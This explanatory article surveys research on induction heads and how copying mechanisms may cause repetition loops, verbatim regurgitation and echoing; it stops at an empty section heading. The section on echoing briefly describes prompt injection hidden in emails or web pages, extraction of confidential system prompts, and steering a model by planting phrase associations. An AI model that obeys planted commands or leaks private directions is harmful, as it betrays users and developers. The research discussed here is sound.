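# Copying mechanisms behind repetition loops and verbatim regurgitation in language models

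## How a language model copies from its context, and the three failures linked to copying

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Much of that prediction is copying. A surname on the first page of a document will probably appear again on the second, and a variable in code keeps its spelling throughout, so a model predicts much better if it can find earlier text in its input and reproduce what followed it. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have found components that do this and named them induction heads.

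Researchers also suspect that induction heads play a role in three failures. In a repetition loop, a model outputs the same sequence of words over and over until it reaches a length limit. In regurgitation, it reproduces a long passage of its training text word for word. In echoing, it repeats instructions from its input, such as a developer's confidential directions or a command that an attacker has planted in a web page. All three look like copying, but they don't necessarily share a mechanism.

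### From prompt to output

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, splits "windowpane" into *window*, *p* and *ane*. Given the tokens $w_1,\dots,w_t$, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token, $p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's output thus becomes part of its context, so any mechanism that copies from the context can also copy what the model has just written.

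Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a temperature $\tau$, which replaces each probability $p(v)$ with a number proportional to $p(v)^{1/\tau}$. For example, if two candidates have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, setting $\tau=0.5$ changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

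Nearly all current language models are transformers, and work on copying mostly describes them using terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, at its own position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream, and the model converts it into logits at the last position.

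Layers come in two kinds. MLP layers consist of neurons, simple units that respond to patterns in the stream, and they work on one position at a time. Attention layers consist of heads, and only heads move information from one position to another. A head's calculation has two separable parts. One part sets where the head reads. At position $i$ the head computes a query from the stream vector $h_i$, and at every position $j\le i$ a key, and the fit between the two gives an attention weight:

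$$a_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i\cdot k_j),\qquad q_i=W_Q h_i,\quad k_j=W_K h_j.$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ at each position $i$ sum to one. The other part of the head determines what information moves to position $i$, where the head adds $W_O\sum_j a_{ij}W_V h_j$ to the residual stream. The model learns all four matrices during training.

### The induction circuit

Suppose a model is given the sequence *mip tov rul zeb mip*, where each invented word is a single token. The model can't have learned in training that *tov* follows *mip*, so it has to get this from the context. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to find the earlier *mip* and predict *tov* next.

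The earlier one is a previous-token head. At every position it attends to the position just before and writes into the stream a record of which token stands there. After it has run, the stream holds this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | mip | tov | rul | zeb | mip |
| Record of the previous token | none | mip | tov | rul | zeb |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5, its query carries the current token, *mip*. Its keys carry the records in the bottom row, not the tokens themselves. The query therefore matches the key at position 2, where the record reads *mip*, and most of the attention goes there. The head copies the identity of the token at position 2, *tov*, into the stream at position 5, which raises the logit of *tov*, and the model outputs *tov*. With *tov* as the current token, the query matches the key at position 3, and the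 model outputs *rul*. The circuit can continue through any sequence, even a nonsensical one, as long as there is a match.

The shift by one place does the real work. Without the record, position 2 would hold only *tov*, which has nothing in common with *mip*, and the head would have no reason to attend there. This is why the mechanism needs two attention layers, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also notes. When the context contains no match, the weights must still sum to one, and the head's attention rests mostly on the first token, from which it copies next to nothing. (A position that soaks up attention in this way is an attention sink.)

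Elhage and colleagues worked this out in toy models with two attention layers and no MLPs, and even there the simple account is not quite complete. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested it by overwriting the heads' attention with idealised versions, and reported the results in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the performance that the model loses without its previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and matching on two tokens in a row added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

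In large models the circuit is much harder to trace, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the attended token's logit (copying). The LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* points out that this definition differs from the two-head mechanism. A head may show the behaviour through a more complicated arrangement of earlier heads.

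### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads, experimenters show a model a random sequence of $N$ tokens twice and measure where each head attends during the second copy. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give the formula, under the name of induction score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{a_{N+1,\,2}+a_{N+2,\,3}+\dots+a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}.$$

Each term is the attention weight from a token in the second copy to the place in the first copy just after that token's earlier occurrence. For *mip tov rul zeb* shown twice, $N=4$ and the sum has three terms. Suppose that one head has these weights (the numbers are made up):

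| Position $i$ | Current token | Token that followed it before | Weight on that token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | mip | tov (position 2) | 0.90 |
| 6 | tov | rul (position 3) | 0.80 |
| 7 | rul | zeb (position 4) | 0.55 |

The head scores $(0.90+0.80+0.55)/3=0.75$. A head that spread its attention evenly over everything so far would have weights of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7 and would score 0.17, which is high for a head with no preference. Longer sequences lower this score. Bajaj and colleagues use $N=1000$, where an even spread scores about 0.0007.

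The score measures where a head reads but not what it writes, so it captures only half of the behavioural definition. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that promote them, suggests that the other half matters, because an attention-only score was worse at identifying those examples than a measure of the whole head.

### Ablation and activation patching

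If a model's induction heads are all highly active during a repetition loop, that is weak evidence that they cause the loop. The context is full of repeats, so every induction head has plenty to match, regardless of what started the loop or keeps it going. The heads may be driving the output, adding a little to a prediction that other components have already determined, or writing something that a later layer cancels. Telling these cases apart requires intervening on the model.

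Ablation means switching off a component to see what the model does without it. The crudest form replaces a head's output with zeros. Mean ablation instead uses the head's average output over a sample of ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues also use a version that freezes all attention patterns, so that removing a head changes the information later heads move between positions but not which positions they attend to.

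Because any damage can make a model worse, a good experiment also removes an equal number of heads at random. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison on synthetic token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and a 3-billion-parameter model did badly but better than chance. Removing random heads made little or no difference. Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports that ablating even a few induction heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, cut performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%.

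Bajaj and colleagues got less consistent results. They gave models a list of 500 common words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and recorded the probability of the word that had followed it in the list. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, that probability fell from 0.0042 with one induction head removed to 0.0002 with a hundred removed. Removing random heads instead raised it in every model but one. Llama-3.1-8B gave the following word little extra probability even before ablation, so removing heads could not lower it much.

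Ablation can make a head look more or less important than it is. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head may shift the input to an MLP layer and break neurons there, which makes a head with no real role look important. If a mechanism uses two heads but needs only one, removing either has little effect, so both look unimportant. Heads may also compensate for one another across a whole network. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes a 160-million-parameter model in which some heads' induction scores rose while others' fell sharply. A null result from ablating a few heads is therefore hard to interpret.

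Activation patching replaces a value inside the model, whereas ablation removes it. Suppose we run the model on *mip tov rul zeb mip* and save one head's output at the last position. We then run it on a second prompt, in which the final *mip* follows four other invented words, and replace the same head's output at the last position with the saved one. If the probability of *tov* rises, the saved output must have carried *tov*, because the word occurs nowhere in the second prompt. Ablation tests whether a head is necessary, while patching in this direction tests what its output can cause in a context that otherwise gives no support for it.

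### Token and concept induction heads

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used patching of this sort in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* to show that models copy in two ways. The idea came from research on reading, where some people with brain injuries can understand what a printed word means but not its exact form. One such patient read CANARY aloud as "parrot". A language model may also have one route for exact tokens and another for meanings.

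In their prompts a run of random tokens appears twice, and after the first run comes a word or name of several tokens, $c_1c_2\dots c_m$. The second prompt has different tokens throughout its first half. Feucht and colleagues patched one head at a time, at the last random token before the word was due again, and looked at the probability of the word's *second* token, one step further on:

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(h)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Big(P(c_2\mid h\text{ patched})-P(c_2\mid h\text{ not patched})\Big).$$

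A head that copies token by token should barely raise the probability of $c_2$ at that point, since $c_1$ comes first. A head that does raise it is probably copying the whole word. To find the heads that copy token by token, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured each head's effect on the probability of the first one.

The two rankings shared few heads at the top, in all four of the open models they tested. Attention patterns differed as well. Just before copying "windowpane", token induction heads in Llama-2-7b attend to *window*, the next token, whereas concept induction heads attend to *ane*, the end of the word, where models tend to store the meaning of a multi-token word. Mean ablation then separated the two in use. These are the results for Llama-2-7b:

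| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | largely unaffected | accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |

Models can still copy English words after either ablation because the remaining route is enough. With the top 32 token induction heads removed, models prompted to copy text began to paraphrase it. Llama-2-7b turned "in many cases" into "many times", and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Patching also suggested that the concept route copies meaning. When the researchers took concept heads' outputs from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, Llama-2-7b produced the Chinese word for "child".

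The separation is less clean in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept heads also hurt the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token heads also hurt translation. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two routes may still be partly fused because the model was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, against 2 trillion or more for the others. Some individual heads do both kinds of copying. Still, later work also suggests two routes. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a split in behaviour consistent with two routes, where the token route amounts to counting which token followed the current one earlier in the context. According to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, concept heads still form when developers train a model to copy less.

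Loops, regurgitation and echoing all involve exact wording. If copying heads cause them, token induction heads are the natural suspects.

### Defining the three failures

A **repetition loop** is an output in which, from some point $T$ on, each token equals the one $n$ positions earlier: $w_t=w_{t-n}$ for all $t>T$. The repeated unit is a single token when $n=1$ and may be a paragraph when $n=40$. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, describe a loop as a prefix followed by copies of a fixed unit, which makes the chance of escape easy to calculate. The probability that a loop continues is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. If each token of a ten-token unit has probability 0.99, the loop has about a 90% chance of completing the next cycle and a 37% chance of completing the next ten. Random sampling that only adjusts the temperature always has some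 chance of escaping the loop, but greedy decoding has none if the loop's next token remains the most probable at every position.

Greedy decoding must eventually loop if nothing stops it. A model with a finite context window has finitely many possible contexts, so one must recur, and because greedy decoding is deterministic, everything after it recurs too. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) presents looping as a direct consequence of this. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 allow around $10^{4699}$ contexts, so this argument doesn't explain why a loop would start after only a few hundred tokens.

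Real outputs are finite, so detecting a loop requires a threshold for how much repetition counts. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) require at least three full cycles covering at least 2,000 characters. Loops waste computation. Seven fairly small reasoning models sometimes used their whole 32,000-token budget without starting their answer, and 94% of those runs contained a loop. Those models used greedy decoding, but loops also occur with sampling. At default sampling settings, Chen and Wang found loops in 21% of Qwen3-4B's outputs and 16% of Llama-3.1-8B's when the prompt called for structured text such as lists or records, compared with 0% and 7% for prose.

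Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) set out the standard test for **regurgitation** in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context, or $k$-extractable, if the training data contain some $k$-token string $p$ followed directly by $s$, and the model produces $s$ when given $p$ under greedy decoding. In their example, the training data include "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model supplies the number when given the first four words. The continuation need not appear in the prompt, and when it doesn't, the model has to recall it from its weights, the numbers set during training. This threatens privacy when the model recalls a phone number, and raises a copyright issue when it recalls a passage from a novel.

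The length of $s$ matters because a capable model can guess a short continuation that it never memorised. Carlini and colleagues require 50 tokens, about 25 words. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tried ten tokens on Wikipedia and found that the model OLMo 2 32B completed passages absent from its training data about 24% as often as passages it had trained on. They argue that showing memorisation requires a comparison with similar text that the model cannot have seen. The greedy test can also undercount memorisation, because it rejects a passage that differs from the original by one token. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) warns that the test can miss a memorised continuation altogether when the greedy choice leads to different text.

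Cooper and colleagues also give the clearest case of copying that is not regurgitation. A model told to "repeat after me" and given a passage from its training data will reproduce the passage exactly, but it does equally well with text that was not in its training data. Because the passage was in the prompt, the matching output is no evidence that the model memorized it.

In **echoing**, too, the copied text is in the context. A model echoes an instruction $s$ from its context if its output contains $s$, or a long unbroken run of its tokens, where the application did not call for it. The instruction may be part of a system prompt, the standing directions that a developer places ahead of the user's message and often wants to keep private. It may also come from prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in an email or web page that the model will process, so that the model follows it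 instead of its user or developer. Echoing can let an outsider hijack an application, either by reading the private directions or by getting a planted command into output that other software acts on. Repeating an instruction is separate from following it. A model that forwards a user's files because of a command hidden in an email has followed the injection, but it may not have repeated any of it.

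## The view that copying circuits cause the failures

Most research that attributes these failures to copying circuits is about repetition loops. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) divides explanations of loops into those based on repetition in the training text and those based on the trained network. In the second group, researchers name copying circuits as the mechanism.

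On this view, a repetition loop happens when a useful copying mechanism works on the model's own output. Supporters argue that each time a model repeats a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, and that induction heads do the kind of copying that would have this effect. They add that models without these heads are much worse at reproducing their context in order.

### The self-reinforcement effect

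In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles. Under greedy decoding, it kept repeating sentences such as "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands". Immediate repeats make up only about 0.02% of the sentences in the training corpus, so the model had seen few examples to imitate.

Xu and colleagues wrote out a sentence 100 times, fed the result to the model and compared each token's probability in later copies with its probability in the first. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. Over 90% of tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first, and the average probability kept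 rising with almost every further copy until it levelled off. The researchers call this the self-reinforcement effect.

Xu and colleagues also measured the share of tokens that had both gained probability and become the model's first choice, since greedy decoding would output those. That share rose in the same way. The probability of real sentences rose faster than that of random strings, and sentences that started out more probable were generally reinforced more strongly. Greedy decoding favours probable sentences, so its output is prone to loop. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model has learned a shortcut: finding the same words earlier in the text and copying the next one.

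Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the effect in much larger models. When they repeated "Answer is A" in a prompt to LLaMA-7B, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then tested eleven models with 125 million to 65 billion parameters, and in all of them, repeating a sentence ten times made it much more probable. Even for random strings, the probability rose from near 0 to near 1. Xu and colleagues had found a weaker effect for random strings, and Yan and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because their own models were larger and trained on more data.

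Repetition can raise a token's probability even when the whole sentence doesn't recur. Yan and colleagues also kept two tokens fixed and replaced the others with new random tokens in each copy, similar to writing "Apple logo is red" and then "Apple juice is red". After several repeats, the probability of the second fixed token rose from about 0 to 0.4 when the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them, regardless of the distance.

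Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences and trained it to give each new copy a lower probability than the last. This reversed the self-reinforcement effect and cut the share of duplicate sentences in greedy output from 14.5% to 2.85%, which is good evidence that the effect helps sustain loops. But looping can also fall substantially while the effect persists. A different training method, which favours tokens that haven't yet appeared, left the effect in place and still cut the share to 5.24%.

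### Why young loops are easier to escape

A made-up example shows how quickly reinforcement can trap a model. Suppose a model has just finished a sentence and might repeat it, and treat the whole repeat as one choice with probability $p$. The log-odds of repeating are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Let $p$ start at 0.20, and let each earlier occurrence add 1 to the log-odds:

| Earlier occurrences | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
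|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −1.39 | −0.39 | 0.61 | 1.61 | 2.61 |
| Probability of the sentence | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Probability of something else | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Random sampling prevents loops mainly by breaking them early. A model that has written the sentence once has a 60% chance of moving on to something else, and the chance that it writes the sentence three more times in a row is $0.40\times0.65\times0.83$, or about 22%. Once it has written the sentence four times, the chance of three more is about 90%.

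Greedy decoding has no such protection. By the second occurrence, the probability of repeating exceeds one half, so no alternative can be more likely, and each further repeat widens the gap.

A sentence's initial probability also affects how quickly repetition takes hold. With the same increments, a sentence that starts at 0.02 needs four earlier occurrences to pass one half, while the one that starts at 0.20 needs two. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that sampling helps because it produces less probable sentences to begin with, and because its random choices can interrupt a repeat before reinforcement builds up.

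### How induction heads could produce the effect

If a sentence has appeared four times, an induction head has four matches to copy from, and the same token follows each one.

Suppose one matching position gets as much attention as the rest of the context combined, which is half of the head's attention. Two such positions get two thirds between them, three get three quarters, and four get four fifths. The head copies the same token from all of them, so its push towards that token grows with each repeat, but by less each time. (The constant increment in the example above is a simplification.) This fits the measured pattern, in which probabilities rise and then level off.

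Induction heads also behave this way on real text. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam describes giving GPT2-XL a long Harry Potter passage that repeats its first paragraph. In one head, almost every token in the repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed it the first time. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-2-7b. When a sentence repeated an item named earlier, the induction heads attended selectively to that item, which they did not do in control sentences.

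The simple induction circuit does not explain all of the effect. When Yan and colleagues separated their two fixed tokens with random ones, the token just before the second fixed token was different each time. The circuit would find no match there, yet the probability still rose to 0.2. Either another mechanism contributes, or induction heads in large models match more loosely than the simple account allows.

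Neither team looked for the components responsible for self-reinforcement. Xu and colleagues left the role of architecture to future work, while Yan and colleagues studied the model as a whole and traced the effect to the statistics of its training data. We need experiments that remove induction heads to connect them to the effect.

### Serial recall without induction heads

Psychologists use the term serial recall for reproducing a list in its original order. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) looked for this tendency in small GPT-2 models they had trained. They gave the models a random list of 500 tokens, repeated one token from the middle, and measured the probability of the token that had followed it in the list. Bajaj and colleagues later ran the same test on larger models.

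Early in training, after about 1,000 steps, the probability of that next token rose roughly tenfold. When the researchers ablated the roughly 5% of heads with the highest induction scores, the preference disappeared. Ablating the same number of other heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect. Matching the layers makes this a stricter control than removing heads at random.

The largest of these models had only 353 million parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that induction works in more complicated ways in larger networks. In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where the 500-word test gave mixed results, Bajaj and colleagues added a task in which the model had to copy a list. Their prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters, each followed by its copy, except that the model had to write the last copy itself. The table gives the probability that, after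 writing one letter, the model went on to the letter that came next in the list:

| Model | No heads removed | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
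| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing 50 induction heads leaves the two instruction-tuned models hardly able to copy a list in order, whereas removing 50 random heads barely affects them. The results for the base models are less clear. In base Llama, removing 25 random heads does slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads. Removing 100 random heads ruins performance on the task in three of the four models, so we can't learn much about induction heads in particular from the comparison at that size.

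The induction heads that matter also seem to be spread through the network. In the version of the experiment with 500 words, removing induction heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number from across all the layers.

These experiments show that models need induction heads to reproduce arbitrary sequences, which is the strongest causal evidence for this part of the argument. They don't test loops, and one result is evidence against the view that induction heads cause them. When Bajaj and colleagues removed induction heads from the base versions of Llama and Mistral, the models became more likely to output the current word again, which is how a one-word loop begins.

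### The withdrawn paper on "induction head toxicity"

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, made the most direct case that induction heads cause loops. They posted the paper in May 2025 and withdrew it in December with the comment "Need to be refined", which doesn't identify an error. Their argument is still worth going through because other researchers rely on it.

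Their idea is that many heads normally contribute to the choice of the next token, but that during repetition the induction heads drown out the rest. They call this tendency toxicity. To measure it, they first find a model's induction heads by activation patching on artificial copying tasks. They then split the heads' contributions to the logits at step $t$ into a part from the induction heads, $l_{\text{ind}}$, and a part from all other heads, $l_{\text{other}}$. The toxicity ratio compares the sizes of the two:

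$$\tau_t=\frac{\lVert l_{\text{ind}}\rVert}{\lVert l_{\text{ind}}\rVert+\lVert l_{\text{other}}\rVert}.$$

In the experiments, a ratio of 0.65 or more counts as toxic and one below 0.5 as normal. A high ratio doesn't establish that induction heads decide the next token, because a head that adds the same amount to every logit makes its contribution larger without changing any probability.

Wang and colleagues tracked the ratio in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over 512 new tokens. It rose sharply on a task that called for 512 repetitions (the toxic condition) and stayed fairly low on two sets of exam-style questions. The model's uncertainty about the next token also fell more than five times as fast in the toxic condition. But because this task asks for repetition, high induction-head activity is weak evidence that these heads cause the model's failure to stop. The researchers also say that artificial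 copying tasks may not reflect repetition in ordinary text.

They also proposed dividing each induction head's output by $\log(t+2)$ as generation proceeds. By the hundredth token, the heads operate at about 22% of their original strength, and a toxicity ratio of 0.65 drops to about 0.29. The paper proves that the ratio falls, but this is only arithmetic, since shrinking one part of a total always shrinks its share. Experiments would be needed to show whether the model then behaves better.

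The reported results conflict. According to the text, the treated model follows requested repetition counts up to 512, but the results table lists 118.9 for that target. It lists 186.7 for a harsher version that divides by $t$, even though the paper recommends the logarithm. The treatment seems to do little damage to ordinary writing, since perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 2.21 to 2.25. However, the scaling depends on how much the model has written, not on whether it is repeating itself, so it would weaken copying just as much late in a long answer that needs accurate names and numbers.

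In March 2026, three months after the withdrawal, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues still used the toxicity theory to explain loops. The paper surveys attacks that waste a provider's computing power by making a model write far too much, for example by making it loop. It attributes loops to "coordinated repetition-promoting circuits spanning attention heads, downstream neurons, and latent features". These neurons respond to repetition and are the subject of *Repetition Neurons* (2024).

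The survey also draws on other research into induction heads, so its account would still have support without the withdrawn paper. But its claim that induction heads dominate the logits and suppress other heads' contributions comes from that paper and is best treated as a hypothesis.

### Extending the view to echoing and regurgitation

Wang et al. and Zhang et al. propose that copying circuits explain repetition. Extending this explanation to the other two failures is conjecture, although it has some support from published experiments for echoing.

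This view is easier to extend to echoing, because the text to be copied is already in the context. Suppose a system prompt contains the sentence "The staff discount code is PLUM7." If a user gets the model to write "The staff discount", induction heads can match those words and supply the rest. On this account, the model should reproduce the exact wording, and do so as readily for a harmless sentence as for a secret one. The account doesn't explain why the model writes the first few words, before there is anything to match.

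Yan and colleagues come closest to arguing for this view in print. In one experiment, they gave a model worked maths problems, each containing the phrase "Let's think step by step." The examples made the model much more likely to write the phrase. When the researchers replaced the line break before the phrase with random tokens, most of that increase disappeared. The token just before the phrase was triggering the copy, as expected from an induction head.

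In another experiment, Yan and colleagues added an irrelevant phrase, such as "Looking forward to your choice," to multiple-choice examples whose right answer was D, and to the test question. With two examples in the prompt, accuracy on questions whose answer was D was 14.6 percentage points higher than with none. Without the added phrase, the gain was 7.7 points. They warn that someone could steer a model by planting such connections.

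Neither experiment is quite a case of echoing. In the first, the repeated phrase was part of the format the model was supposed to follow, and in the second, the planted text changed the answer without the model having to repeat it. Hidden instructions also usually appear once, whereas the effect that Yan and colleagues describe grows with repetition. They didn't examine individual heads, so their results are consistent with the copying account but don't confirm it.

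Regurgitation is much harder to explain with copying circuits, because the passage usually isn't in the context for a head to copy. Copying heads might still contribute a little. With a song, for instance, the model could recall the first chorus from its weights and copy the later ones from its own output. Copying heads could also turn a recalled passage into a loop by repeating it.

There is also some evidence against a shared mechanism. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Hernandez and colleagues showed in 2022 that repeated training data disproportionately damages induction heads. Wang and colleagues interpret that work as evidence that repeated data pushes models towards memorisation. If they are right, a model can become more prone to regurgitation while its copying heads get weaker.

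## The view that training data and imperfect learning cause repetition loops

The main rival to the copying-circuit view is that repetition loops originate in the training text. People repeat themselves when they write. An article about a battalion uses the word "battalion" in most of its sentences, and court opinions are full of stock phrases. A model that learns to predict such text also learns to repeat.

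A newer version of this view concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Some of them loop often even though the models whose text they were trained on hardly ever do. Researchers who noticed this think the cause is imperfect learning, in which the model learns the easy step of repeating earlier reasoning but not the hard step of taking the reasoning further.

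### Words that many other words lead to

An early data-side theory came from Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*. They analysed a simplified model that chooses each word by looking only at the word before it. Under greedy decoding, such a model loops as soon as any word recurs, because the same word always has the same successor. The theory says that the likeliest words to recur are those with high inflow, which is the sum of a word's probabilities after every possible predecessor:

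$$\text{inflow}(w)=\sum_v P(w\mid v).$$

Suppose "to" follows "according" with probability 0.95, "belongs" with 0.9 and "due" with 0.8 (the numbers are made up). These three probabilities alone give "to" an inflow of 2.65. A common word can still have low inflow if it nearly always follows the same one or two words.

For models that sample at random, Fu and colleagues defined an average repetition probability:

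$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\mathrm{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}.$$

Here $B$ is the matrix of probabilities that one word follows another. Each diagonal entry of $B^{2k}$ is the probability that the model is back at its starting word after $2k$ steps, the length of two trips around a $k$-word loop. The trace, tr, adds up these probabilities over the vocabulary. An average word has $\zeta n$ possible successors, so dividing by $(\zeta n)^k$ adjusts for the number of available routes.

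Fu and colleagues proved an upper bound on $R$ that rises with inflow, and concluded that language itself causes repetition. But a higher bound on $R$ doesn't mean that $R$ itself is higher. To extend the result to real models, they also had to assume that the next word depends mostly on the previous one, which poorly describes a transformer that can copy from hundreds of tokens back.

To reduce repetition, they merged word pairs in which the first word strongly predicts the second, so that "involved in" becomes a single token. With this change, 29% of the text sampled from a model trained on Wikipedia lay in repeated snippets of two or more words, compared with 37% for a standard sampling method and 92% for greedy decoding. Even so, in one of their sample outputs, the statement that a battalion was involved in Operation Iraqi Freedom appears four times, with little changed but the month.

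In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) then tested whether this remedy worked because of inflow. Merging all the high-inflow pairs affected 31% of the words in the training text and cut the share of repeated word pairs in greedy output from 47% to 42%. Merging only the ones that also occurred more than once in a passage affected 8% of the words and did nearly as well, at 44%. Merging the same number of high-inflow pairs at random raised the share to 52%. The remedy seems to have worked mainly because it removed repeats from the training text.

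### Training on more and less repetitive text

Li and colleagues measured repetition as the share of word pairs in a text that duplicate another pair:

$$\text{rep-}2=1-\frac{\text{number of different pairs}}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

"The cat sat the cat sat" contains five word pairs, two of which repeat earlier ones, so it scores 0.4. The researchers took five collections of text (Wikipedia articles, web pages, court opinions, medical papers and scientific papers), sorted the passages in each from least to most repetitive by this score, and divided each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words. They then trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part.

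Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text. Their greedy output contained more than ten times as much repetition as the training text. The correlation is strong, but sorting text by repetition probably also sorts it by other properties. The most repetitive passages in an encyclopaedia may be lists and sports results, for example, and a model trained on those could loop for reasons other than the number of repeats.

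To deal with this, Li and colleagues trained models on whole collections and hid some of the repetition from them. Whenever a phrase occurred more than once in a passage, there was a 60% chance that the model could not attend to any of its occurrences. A control version hid the same number of words at random. The restrictions applied only during training. The table shows rep-2 for greedy output afterwards:

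| Training text | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47% | 38% | 10% | 4% |
| Court opinions | 52% | 39% | 10% | 3% |
| Web pages | 74% | 63% | 25% | 5% |

This is the best causal evidence for the data view. However, the treatment also raised perplexity on real Wikipedia text from 22 to 28. Models evidently use earlier repeats to predict ordinary text, and they do so selectively. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated phrases and found that hiding the first occurrence noticeably lowered the probability of the second only when the phrase was about the topic of the passage. It made almost no difference for grammatical phrases and fixed expressions.

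However, the experiment doesn't separate the data view from the copying view. The treatment leaves the training text unchanged but blocks attention to earlier occurrences, which induction heads depend on. Models trained this way may loop less because they have weaker induction heads.

Li and colleagues also argue that other remedies for loops work because they penalise repetition in the training data. One such method discourages the model from predicting any word already in the context. It cut the share of repeated four-word sequences from 33% under ordinary training to 4%. The share was 7% when the method was applied only to words that really were repeats, and 11% when it was applied to an equal number of randomly chosen words. Targeting repeats therefore worked better than targeting random words, but random words still gave most of the improvement.

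They treat the self-reinforcement effect as another by-product of learning from repetitive text. In their tests, Xu and colleagues' method for reversing the effect lowered the same figure only from 33% to 28%, whereas hiding repeated words lowered it to 2%.

Larger models loop less, up to a point. In the OPT family, repetition fell steeply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Further training on examples of instructions and answers can help, depending on the examples. Llama 2 7B had a rep-2 of 48% before such training. Its score was 15% after training on Alpaca, a set of short instructions and answers with little repetition, and 54% after training instead on a more repetitive set built from Wikipedia. The two sets differ in much besides repetition, so this comparison is only suggestive.

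### Looping in reasoning models

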